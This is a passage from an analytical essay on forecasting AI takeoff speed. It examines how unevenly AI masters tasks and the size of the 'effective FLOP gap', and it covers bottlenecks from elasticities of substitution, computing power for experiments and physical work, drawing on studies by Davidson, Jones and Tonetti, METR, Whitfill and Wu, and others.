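To predict when AI will be able to do a task, a forecaster needs to know how difficult the task is for AI and how fast AI is improving. Ho's team estimate that the capability of the best systems rose by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale. It is much harder to estimate the difficulty of a task that AI can barely do yet.

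Suppose the best system scores 1% on a new benchmark. If the benchmark's slope is 4, then under the formula the system is 1.15 units below the capability needed to score 50%, and it will get there in about two years at the current rate. If the slope is 1, the gap is 4.6 units and will take more than eight years to close. Scores close to zero aren't enough to tell which slope is right. Ho and his co-authors suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for a similar reason, since most systems still do badly on them.

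*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the intervals on Epoch's index, like those on an IQ scale, come from the assumptions of the statistical model. A steady rise of 0.55 units a year therefore need not mean that AI becomes able to do the same number of new tasks every year.

Many tasks have no benchmark. Test designers have little use for questions that every system gets right or every system gets wrong, because they don't distinguish one system from another. Epoch AI looks for tests that leading systems haven't yet mastered, and it calculates a score for a field only if a system gets between 5% and 95% on at least two of that field's benchmarks. Ho's team acknowledge that their collection probably contains too much mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks are often unrealistic. Tasks that are hard to mark, such as choosing a research direction,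 may be missing from the table even if they determine how much of the research AI can take over.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends using several measures, including how performance changes when an AI has more computation or more attempts at a problem. A much higher score on the index is good evidence that a system will do better on most tests. When AIs' abilities on a task diverge from the general trend and the task has its own benchmark, Ho and his co-authors suggest that it may be better to extrapolate from scores on that benchmark.

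## How AI's uneven strengths spread automation over time

A forecaster who accepts a single capability scale still has to estimate how far apart the tasks lie on it. If an AI that can do the easiest fifth of cognitive tasks can almost do the hardest, partial automation will be brief. If the tasks lie far apart, people and AIs will share the work for years.

### Comparative advantage when AI is scarce

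People can keep some work even when AI is better at all of it. Suppose each research project needs one experiment plan and one program. In a day, a person can write four plans or four programs, and an AI can write eight plans or 40 programs. The AI gives up five programs for each plan it writes, while a person gives up only one, so people have the comparative advantage in planning.

A laboratory with ten people and one AI completes the most projects if the people write all the plans and the AI writes all the programs. It then completes 40 projects a day, compared with about 27 if the people and the AI work separately. The AI could write plans twice as fast as a person, but any time it spent on them would reduce the number of projects completed.

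Now suppose the laboratory has 100 AIs. They can write all the programs with time to spare, so most of them write plans too, and the laboratory completes 700 projects a day. The people still write plans and add about 33 projects a day, but that is now a twentieth of the total instead of five sixths. Their work has also become easy to replace. An AI writes as many plans in half a day as a person writes in a whole day, so if an AI costs $20 a day to run, the laboratory has no reason to pay a person more than $10 a day.

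A shortage of AIs therefore preserves human work only until there are enough AIs for every task. People are much harder to replace if the AIs can't write a usable plan at all, because ten people then limit the laboratory to 40 projects a day however many AIs it runs. This inability matters more for takeoff than the shortage does. In Davidson's model, computation is usually plentiful by the time AI is good enough to replace researchers, so the length of partial automation depends mainly on how much harder it is to train AI for some tasks than for others.

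### Why AI masters some tasks first

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives many reasons why training requirements differ between tasks. AI has an advantage at tasks that resemble its general training material, tasks with many human demonstrations or a lot of human feedback, and tasks for which developers have built a specialised system. A task that takes seconds per attempt requires much less computation to learn than one that takes months. Some systems also have to learn in simulation before applying their skills in the real world, which adds an obstacle.

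How well AI performs also depends on the work itself. AI does well on tasks where it helps to memorise a lot of information or to work without sleep or boredom, and on problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find. It is at a disadvantage where mistakes can do serious harm. Driving, for example, requires far more reliability than drafting an email.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) separates the cost of verifying AI output from the cost of producing it. In its model, a task is automated only if AI can do it cheaply and a person can verify the output at an affordable cost. The cost of verification rises sharply for tasks whose results take a long time to appear. People may therefore keep doing those tasks after AI can do them cheaply, while AI takes over other tasks in the same profession.

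### Estimates of the effective FLOP gap

In 2023 or earlier, Davidson estimated the effective FLOP gap between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them. The largest training run he knew of at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The lowest estimates come from single abilities. In Go, about 2,800 Elo points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world. Each doubling of training computation raised the rating of DeepMind's Go program by roughly 300 to 700 points. Closing the gap would therefore take four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude more computation. The gap is half as large if the starting point is a player just below professional level.

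Davidson based his IQ estimate on studies of brain volume, from which he concluded that a 10% bigger brain might add 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If AI improves with size in the same way, and training computation rises with the square of size, this gain takes two orders of magnitude more training computation. The estimate falls to one order of magnitude for a narrower IQ range, from 70 to 125. For that narrower range, it falls to half an order of magnitude if training computation rises only in proportion to size, as it does for people, who don't get extra years of experience for having bigger brains.

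These estimates leave out the differences between tasks, which are the main reason to expect a wide gap. Go is only one game, and a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. Davidson therefore treated such figures as too low.

To compare different tasks, Davidson used Lukas Finnveden's extrapolations of how language models would perform on a set of benchmarks as they grew. In these extrapolations, the last benchmark to pass 90% needed four or five orders of magnitude more training computation than the first. Davidson reduced this to about three, partly because one benchmark closely resembled the models' training and partly because newer methods got more ability from the same computation. He then added two, for a best guess of five, because real work is more varied than language tests chosen to be suitably challenging for the models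 of the time.

Differences in training method could widen the gap further. AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the video game StarCraft, was about the same size as the language model GPT-1 but took about 20,000 times as much computation to train. If some jobs require training like AlphaStar's and others require only a language model, this difference alone would separate their training requirements by more than four orders of magnitude. Davidson found a total gap of eight orders of magnitude plausible.

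His overall guess of four was a compromise between these figures. He lowered it to two or three if 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough for full automation, and raised it to five or six if it would take 10³⁸ or more. Davidson (2023) explains part of this link in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The gap can't be larger than the distance between existing AI and full automation, so the gap has to be small if full automation is easy.

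The wide range matters because takeoff time depends heavily on the size of the gap. In the projections from Cotra's biological anchors framework, training budgets, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double about every two and a half years, so effective compute grows by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year. At that pace, a gap of one order of magnitude takes about three years to cross, a gap of four takes 11, and a gap of eight takes 22. If training budgets grew no faster than the economy, effective compute would grow by 0.26 orders of magnitude a year, and a gap of four would take 15 years. Davidson expected rising investment to bring faster growth, even without AI's help with research: about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 later. At his average of about 0.5, a gap of four takes eight years.

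A small gap could close much faster than this. Davidson expected that developers could increase the largest training run by one to three orders of magnitude just by using a larger share of the world's chips, and thought they could conceivably achieve two of these in a year. A gap of two orders of magnitude might then close in a year without better chips or algorithms, though a gap of four would still need progress from other sources.

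### Why AI might take over whole jobs at once

The best argument for a small gap is that AI may be too awkward to use in a job until it can do nearly all of the job's tasks. If jobs also require similar skills, AI would become ready for many of them at about the same time.

Davidson gave this argument as much weight as the comparisons between tasks. His definition of what AI can "readily" do strengthens the argument, because it allows organisations only a year to rearrange their work. If takeoff lasted decades, they would have much longer to find uses for AI with gaps in its abilities.

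*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to expect automation in blocks. When AI does several consecutive steps, a person has to check only the last result. Suppose an analyst can do a calculation in 30 minutes. An AI gets it right 80% of the time, and checking each attempt takes 28 minutes. If the AI tries again after every failure, the analyst spends an average of 35 minutes checking to get a correct calculation, so working without AI is quicker.

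The next step is to write a report. The AI succeeds 90% of the time, and checking a report takes 20 minutes, or 22 on average after allowing for failures. If the analyst does the calculation and the AI writes the report, the analyst spends 52 minutes on the two steps. If the AI does both and the analyst checks only the report, the chance of success on each attempt falls to 72%, but the average time also falls, to 28 minutes. The AI takes over the calculation even though, taken alone, the analyst does it more cheaply. (The numbers are illustrative, and they assume that checking the report catches every error.)

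In this model, comparative advantage on each step no longer determines whether a human or an AI does it. Improvements in AI may change little until the AI can reliably complete a longer chain of steps, at which point it may take over several at once. AI is less valuable when the steps it can do are scattered through a workflow, because each isolated step needs its own check.

Demirer and his co-authors found patterns like these in data on how people use AI at work. AI did consecutive steps far more often than would happen by chance. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the neighbouring steps. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, it did fewer of those steps when they were scattered. The researchers used a language model to order most occupations' tasks, but they also found clustering in business processes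 that practitioners had ordered.

This supports Davidson's claim that partial automation is awkward. It is weaker evidence that the effective FLOP gap is small, because people may keep doing an isolated task long after AI could do it. Clustering can lead to whole jobs being automated at once, but with years between one job and the next.

### An earlier start and a slower takeoff

A wide gap can also mean automation starts earlier. Suppose the largest training run now uses 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute, full automation requires 10³⁶, and effective compute grows at Cotra's projected pace of 0.36 orders of magnitude a year.

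| Effective FLOP gap (orders of magnitude) | Effective compute for 20% of tasks | Years until 20% | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³⁵ | 19 | 3 |
| 4 | 10³² | 11 | 11 |
| 6 | 10³⁰ | 6 | 17 |

Full automation takes about 22 years in every row because the table leaves out AI's contribution to research. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* points out that including this contribution would make full automation come sooner. The effect would be largest in the last row, where AI starts to help earliest.

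The table holds the difficulty of full automation fixed. Someone who learns that the hardest tasks are harder than expected, but nothing new about the easy ones, should forecast a later end to takeoff but the same start. Davidson's model has trouble representing this because it sets the distance between automating 1% and 20% of tasks at half the effective FLOP gap. If the requirement for 20% stays at 10³² and the gap grows from four orders of magnitude to seven, the requirement for 1% falls from 10³⁰ to about 10²⁸·⁵. Raising the estimated difficulty of the hardest tasks can therefore lower the estimate for the easiest ones and bring forward the investment that early automation attracts.

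### Time horizons in different fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measures some of AI's unevenness more directly by comparing AI's time horizons on nine benchmarks. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the horizons of leading AIs ranged from 50 minutes to more than three hours and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter but doubled at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

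A factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. If both fields keep that pace, the lag stays at two years however long the horizons become. A field whose horizon doubles more slowly falls further behind every year. Differences in the pace of improvement could therefore extend takeoff much more than the current differences in horizons.

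Two years is a short lag when measured in effective compute. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that training runs had been growing by about an order of magnitude every two years. Adding Cotra's projection for better algorithms brings the lag to a little over one order of magnitude, well below Davidson's guess of four orders of magnitude for all cognitive work.

METR's benchmarks probably understate the full spread, though, because they mostly cover tasks that are cheap to run and easy to score, and therefore easier to train AI on. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that the benchmarks don't test. The computer-use results are also uncertain. One benchmark's developers traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so a single weak skill may have hidden other abilities.

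Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* describes the same benchmark, on which people succeeded about 73% of the time and typically took less than two minutes. The best AIs at the time scored a little over 40%, even though they could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read. So a long time horizon on software tasks didn't mean that AI could do every two-minute task.

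Software horizons have since grown too long for METR's tests to measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, puts the limit at 16 hours. METR still expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Three orders of magnitude is about ten doublings, which would take a little more than three years at four months each if every field improved at that pace.

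### Task length and reliability

Task length may be a poor guide to the order in which AI masters tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of what people do at work. Workers with relevant experience judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. The models passed this test 60% of the time, and a tenfold increase in task length lowered that rate by only about seven percentage points. If success fell with length as steeply as it does on average in METR's software tasks, the same increase would lower the rate from 60% to about 17%.

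Newer models improved by roughly the same amount on short and long tasks. Mertens and his co-authors call this a rising tide. Their tide rises gradually over all tasks at once, while the sea in Moravec's landscape covers them one after another. They estimate that the length of tasks models can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. Models therefore reach the same success rate on tasks ten times as long only about nine months later.

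Differences in the reliability that jobs require could spread automation out by much more. In the same data, AI's failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so at that pace, going from one failure in ten to one in a hundred takes seven to nine years. Two tasks of the same length might be automated years apart if an employer can tolerate frequent mistakes in only one of them, unless someone can catch the mistakes cheaply.

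Mertens and colleagues also found that AI's success rate varied by kind of work, from 50% on legal tasks to 69% on the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. They projected that, if recent trends continued, AI would complete most of the tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88–97% of the time by 2030.

These results can't measure the whole effective FLOP gap. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks where AI was likely to save at least 10% of the time needed, which excluded tasks where AI was expected to help little. Disagreement between evaluators about what a manager would accept could also make easy and hard tasks look more alike than they are. But the contrast with METR is evidence against the assumption that all work can be ranked by length, which underlies Tadepalli's estimate of how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks.

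### Progress in particular directions

A single capability scale also leaves out which tasks AI improves at. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) describes an AI tool by the mix of tasks it does and how much of that mix it produces per hour of a worker's supervision. For a worker to benefit, an hour spent supervising the tool must produce more than an hour spent doing the same mix by hand, and the mix must also suit the worker's needs. Suppose a tool produces ten pages of contracts and one page of legal research per hour of supervision, faster than any lawyer could produce both. It is useless to a lawyer who needs only research and can write two pages of it an hour without the tool.

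The first workers to adopt a tool are those whose jobs are short of what it produces. As the tool becomes more productive, it becomes worth using in more jobs with similar needs. Near the point where a tool first becomes worthwhile, small improvements can greatly increase the number of uses. After that point, a worker uses the tool part of the time before relying on it fully. AI can therefore take over the same task at different times in different jobs.

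The effect of AI progress also depends on whether developers improve AI where it is already strong or where it is weak. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) models problems that require two kinds of knowledge. Suppose these are calculation and judgement, and that the difficulty of each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An AI with abilities of 0.9 in calculation and 0.3 in judgement can solve 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of problems alone. A person with abilities of 0.5 and 0.8 can solve 40%. If they can combine partial solutions, together they solve 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

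| AI's calculation and judgement | AI alone | AI and person together | Chance that a person can help when AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 27% | 72% | 62% |
| 1.0 and 0.3 | 30% | 80% | 71% |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 36% | 72% | 56% |

Improving an AI's calculation increases what it and a person can do as a team, and makes people more useful. Improving its judgement lets it do more alone but doesn't increase what the team can do, because the person already had better judgement. If people and AIs can exchange only complete solutions, however, better judgement in the AI may also make people more useful, because the AI stops bringing them some problems that they couldn't have solved either.

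Ide and Talamàs study wages, but their model also bears on takeoff. If the AI's judgement stays at 0.3, it can never solve more than 30% of problems alone, however good its calculation becomes. Developers who build on AI's strengths can therefore raise output while prolonging the period in which it needs people. Fixing its weaknesses shortens that period.

Data may influence which of these paths automation takes. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which doing a task produces data that make AI better at it. If tasks can easily replace one another and extra data remain valuable, investment flows to tasks that already have plenty of data, and AI may never take over the rest. If tasks are harder to substitute, with an elasticity of substitution below one, neglected tasks become valuable enough to attract investment, and AI eventually takes over nearly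 all tasks.

Data from one task can also improve AI at related tasks. If a chain of such links connects every task, automation eventually spreads through the whole economy, whatever the elasticity. The spread can still be very uneven. AI may quickly take over a closely linked core of data-rich industries while people do most of the work elsewhere.

The last tasks can take a long time to automate. With a fixed amount of capital, including computers, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If the share were inversely proportional to time, for example, going from 10% to 1% would take nine times as long as reaching 10% had taken. People would keep doing these tasks because, although AI could do them, computation would be too expensive for it to do them profitably.

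This is the opposite of Davidson's curve, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute unlocks more tasks than the last. Assuming fixed capital explains part of the difference. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy build more machines, growth becomes explosive within a finite time, even if tasks are hard to substitute for one another and the returns to extra data diminish steeply.

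## How strongly unfinished tasks hold back the rest

In the worked example, AIs that could do half the tasks multiplied research by a factor of 2 to 100, depending on the elasticity of substitution.

Arguments about bottlenecks often treat several shortages as one. There may be too few people to do the cognitive work that AI can't. Computing power may be scarce, so that a laboratory with ten times as many ideas can test no more of them than before. Or research may have to wait for physical work or equipment, such as a factory to make a new chip design. A one-dimensional model removes only the shortage of cognitive work, so its users must still estimate how much a lack of chips or factories slows research.

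### Evidence from the US economy

The longest record of partial automation comes from the wider economy. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti studied US private business from 1950 to 2023, along with several industries. They took output and the incomes of workers and capital from government statistics. Because no statistics record which tasks machines do, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines had taken over by each year. According to its answers, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023.

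They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. Productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.2% a year. Without further automation, its growth rate would have been at least 1.5 percentage points lower, so productivity would not have grown at all. Better machines would have added less and less to output, because the tasks still done by people would have limited it. Even if the true pace of automation was only half of ChatGPT's estimate, the economy would have lost at least 45% of its productivity growth without further automation.

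The calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti justify this value with studies of how firms substitute machines for workers, rather than estimating it themselves. Those studies usually find an elasticity of about 0.5. The firms could also respond to prices by giving machines more tasks, which raises the measured elasticity, so the elasticity between tasks should be 0.5 or lower.

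Spending on computers also suggests that computing can't easily replace other inputs. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but the share of business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If firms could easily substitute computing for other inputs, that share would have risen as computing became cheaper. These figures predate most of the recent spending on AI chips, which could push the share up again.

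Takeoff modellers have had little other evidence to use. Tadepalli reports that modellers of AI-driven growth set the elasticity between 0.5 and 0.67, and that they also base it on studies of capital and labour across the economy. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the value is right for AI research.

Jones and Tonetti also fitted a growth model to this history and used it to project future growth. In the projection, growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but very slowly. Output per person is only 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. Whether machines eventually do every task or never do the last 3% makes almost no difference over those 75 years. If AI also makes research 25% more productive at the start, output per person is 22% above trend by 2040.

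This slow path depends on both the bottlenecks and the pace of automation. In the historical data, machines took over about 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year, a rate that halves the human share of tasks in about 40 years. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving that share quadruples the ceiling on output. Quadrupling over 40 years means growth of about 3.5% a year. If AI halved the human share in two years, the ceiling would double every year. An elasticity of 0.5 is compatible with either path, so the simulations support the prediction of a slow takeoff only if AI keeps to the historical pace. Jones and Tonetti call their draft very preliminary and name the ChatGPT estimates as its weakest point.

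### What it would take to speed up research tenfold

Bottlenecks in research could be weaker or stronger than those in the economy as a whole. In Benjamin Jones's model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. He uses the model to work out what would make a field progress ten times as fast. In his example, machines of all kinds already do half of the field's tasks and take up a third of its budget, and the elasticity is 0.5.

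| Share of people's current tasks that AI takes over | How much more productive machines must become |
|---|---|
| Less than about half | No improvement is enough |
| 60% | About 100 times |
| 80% | About 10 times |

If AI automates no new tasks, even infinite productivity at the tasks machines already do makes the field only 2.25 times as fast. At first, a 1% gain in machine productivity speeds the field up by about a third of a percent, because a third of the budget goes to machines, and later gains add less.

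The evidence for an elasticity of 0.5 in research comes mainly from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated the elasticity separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a typical value of about 0.5, with every field below one. However, they compared teams of different people, not teams with different machines. The result shows that a brilliant colleague only partly makes up for a weak one, and it may or may not carry over to AI.

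Jones also argues from history. Telescopes, microscopes and spectrometers improved on human senses almost without limit, and computers transformed some of the main tasks in particle physics, yet the fields using these tools did not speed up in proportion. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, similarly brought a great improvement to one step of drug design without making the whole process much faster. These cases fit an elasticity below one but don't prove it, because if discoveries were getting harder at the same time, better tools may have kept progress from slowing.

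The technology researchers are trying to improve can have its own bottlenecks. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system whose computing costs come from two necessary processes, only one of which AI is good at improving. If each process accounts for half of the cost, making one free only halves the total. AI research would then speed up for a while and slow down again as AI ran out of costs it could easily cut. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and expect it where results are easy to check, as when engineers make a finished model run faster.

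### Computing power for experiments

An AI able to do every cognitive task would remove these limits on thinking, but it would still have to run experiments to test its ideas. If researchers and computing power are hard to substitute for each other, millions of AI researchers in a laboratory would spend most of their time waiting for chips. The laboratory could move chips from running AIs to experiments, but then it would have fewer researchers.

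Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how much computing OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per researcher between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If one can easily replace the other, the laboratories should have responded by using far more computing per researcher.

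When the relative price of computing fell by 1%, computing per researcher rose by about 2.6%, an elasticity of 2.58. By this estimate, a fixed stock of chips would not stop progress from accelerating, because enough extra thought could make up for the lack of new chips. For example, researchers might design experiments more carefully or choose better ones.

But the laboratories' models also grew much larger. If an experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest model to be informative, research depends on how many experiments of that size a laboratory can run. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

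A simplified example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay and a laboratory uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. Use has risen much faster than the price has fallen, which implies an elasticity of 2. Now suppose the laboratory's largest training run has also grown 100-fold. Each full-size experiment now costs ten times as much relative to pay, but the laboratory still runs the same number per researcher, which implies an elasticity of zero.

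The data can't settle which version is right. There are 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the salaries are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources. The biggest gap is in the data on research computing. Whitfill and Wu used a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year.

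That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The size of the ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. That is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, though the two figures may not define research in the same way.

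The first estimate is also uncertain. A different way of calculating computing prices lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of one. If raw computing were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but it changed it completely. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

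The disagreement is about how much a laboratory can learn from small experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, but such runs may reveal little about what works at the largest scales. According to one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for the main stage of training by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale, which suggests that some improvements show their full value only in large runs.

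To learn more, researchers would need figures that AI companies don't publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to report how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AIs that do research, and how that split has changed. They found no public data on how much computing power goes to those AIs.

Waiting time is a related limit. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, and extra AI researchers don't shorten a run that has already started. Laboratories can partly avoid the delay by improving an existing model after its main training, but nobody knows how much this can improve a model.

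### Physical work and equipment

Software research needs little physical work once the chips are in place. Physical bottlenecks matter more for producing chips and for AI's effect on the rest of the economy.

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023) illustrates the argument with an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but does nothing for construction, the economy may only double in size, because essays can't substitute for buildings. The article makes the same point about research that requires summarising papers and then pipetting fluids into test tubes.

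Jones and Tonetti put a number on this for the whole economy. If some tasks account for a share s of total costs and machines become infinitely productive at them, output rises by a factor of:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

If cognitive work is a third of GDP and the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, unlimited cognitive work raises GDP by 50%. If σ is 0.75, it multiplies GDP by about 3.4. Davidson estimates that unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP about fourfold, which follows from the same formula if the share is a half and σ is two thirds. These figures leave out what former office workers would add by moving to physical jobs, and what AI would add by inventing better machines.

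Benjamin Jones expects bottlenecks to compound. If AI speeds up progress tenfold in some fields but not in others, the economy depends most on the industries where technology is improving slowly. Equipment also limits the gain within a single field. In his example, infinitely productive machines speed up research 2.25 times. If AI can do only half of what those machines do, and the other half comes from things like particle accelerators, buildings and electricity, research speeds up only 1.44 times.

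How long physical tasks remain a bottleneck depends on how hard they are to automate. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) adds physical tasks to a growth model in which AI can do any job if it has enough computing power. In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much computation per hour as cognitive work, and machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after 92.

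The 80-year gap between them comes mostly from an assumption that computing power grows by 22% a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, computing power would increase ten-million-fold in less than 14 years. Few people expect such growth to last that long, and the calculation leaves out the time needed to build robots. But it shows that physical work can stay essential for a long time without people having to do it for a century. Bara also considers a case where no amount of computing can automate some physical tasks. People then keep a share of income permanently, but Bara assumes, without showing, that such tasks exist.

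### Software development with AI

Software developers are among the first workers to hand a large part of their job to AI, so their output is the best current evidence of what happens when work is partly automated. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week one year earlier, when the tools were less common. The tools spanned three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

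The table shows a developer's output after adopting all three, as a multiple of output without them. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review and accept changes, and a release is a finished version for users.

| Stage of production | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
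| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks at every step towards the user. Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing code. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these inputs, lower than most takeoff models assume. If the same value applied to AI research, automating half the tasks could multiply output by at most 2.5, compared with 4 at an elasticity of 0.5.

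This is probably too pessimistic. Releases vary in size, so a developer who gets twice as much done may put twice as much into each release and release no more often. Lines of code can overstate output, since AI can write a long program where a short one would do. Part of the drop from 17.3 to 1.3 may therefore come from the units rather than a bottleneck. The study also doesn't measure quality directly, and it leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

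App stores provide a check that doesn't depend on counting releases. Demirer and his co-authors looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose overall, sharply in some stores and hardly at all in others, but total use of new apps in the three months after release didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. If the problem is finding users, it lies outside software production, and a laboratory that uses its own code wouldn't face it.

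### Anthropic's figures on its own research

Data from inside an AI company are more relevant to takeoff forecasts. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In an October securities filing, the company put Claude's share for September above 90%.

This figure measures who writes the code, and leaves out the work of deciding what to build, checking the result and running experiments. It also doesn't show that people write less code than before. If Anthropic's engineers wrote as much as ever and Claude wrote nine times that amount, Claude's share would be 90% although nobody had handed over any work. Demirer's results are another reason for caution, because they show that the quantity of code can grow much more than the amount of finished software.

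Anthropic's estimate of how much research and development work AI does with only high-level human supervision is a better guide to the automated share. Chan and colleagues report that it rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The estimate is based on ratings of 378 categories of work, so it covers much more than coding. However, Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and outsiders can't check them. The estimate also doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

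The task-by-task model gives a rough estimate of the gain in research input. If AI really did 26% of tasks and people moved to the rest, they would have about 35% more time for each remaining task, so research input would rise by at least that much. With unlimited AI labour and an elasticity of 0.5, the maximum gain is about 83%. Research speed-ups in this range would be valuable to a company but far from a takeoff, even though AI wrote nearly all of the code.

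Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different method. In their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the figure has been rising.

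### Whether the limits will loosen

None of this evidence shows that bottlenecks will stay as tight as they are now. Laboratories can reorganise their work around whatever is scarce. The constant-elasticity formula already accounts for people moving to the tasks AI can't do, but not for new ways of doing those tasks. Jones and Tonetti point out that people have tilled soil by hand, with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Their history supports the view that economies find ways round their bottlenecks over decades. The software data offer less support for this happening within a few months or years, because developers with far more code still released only slightly more often.

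Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods, as firms change their equipment and hand more tasks to machines. The evidence supports this but doesn't show that the elasticity rises above one. The usual estimates of about 0.5 already allow for some automation, and the share of income that goes to computers kept falling for two decades after 2000. A takeoff lasting only a few years would also leave little time for slow adjustments.

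In AI research, better judgement might make up for a shortage of chips. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI sometimes beat human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, an AI that always picked the right one would need a twentieth of the computing, but it could make that saving only once. Whitfill and Wu make a similar point about small experiments. If researchers learn to get the same information from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. Progress can't accelerate indefinitely unless they keep getting better at this, but a single gain of that size could be enough for a few years of very fast progress.

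The best-supported reply is that AI may automate the remaining cognitive tasks quickly. Anthropic's estimate of the share of work led by AI rose 25 percentage points in five months, whereas machines in the wider economy took decades to make comparable gains. Fast automation also makes the exact elasticity less important. Tadepalli varied it from 0 to 0.83 in simulations of AI progress and found that knowing its true value would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether software progress explodes, compared with 45% for knowing how fast AI becomes more efficient.

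However, rapid progress on the first quarter of the work is weak evidence about the last tenth. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow progress. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Tadepalli's simulations leave out computing power for experiments, so they can't show whether a laboratory would run short of chips if AI soon learned every cognitive task.

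## What published takeoff forecasts assume and predict

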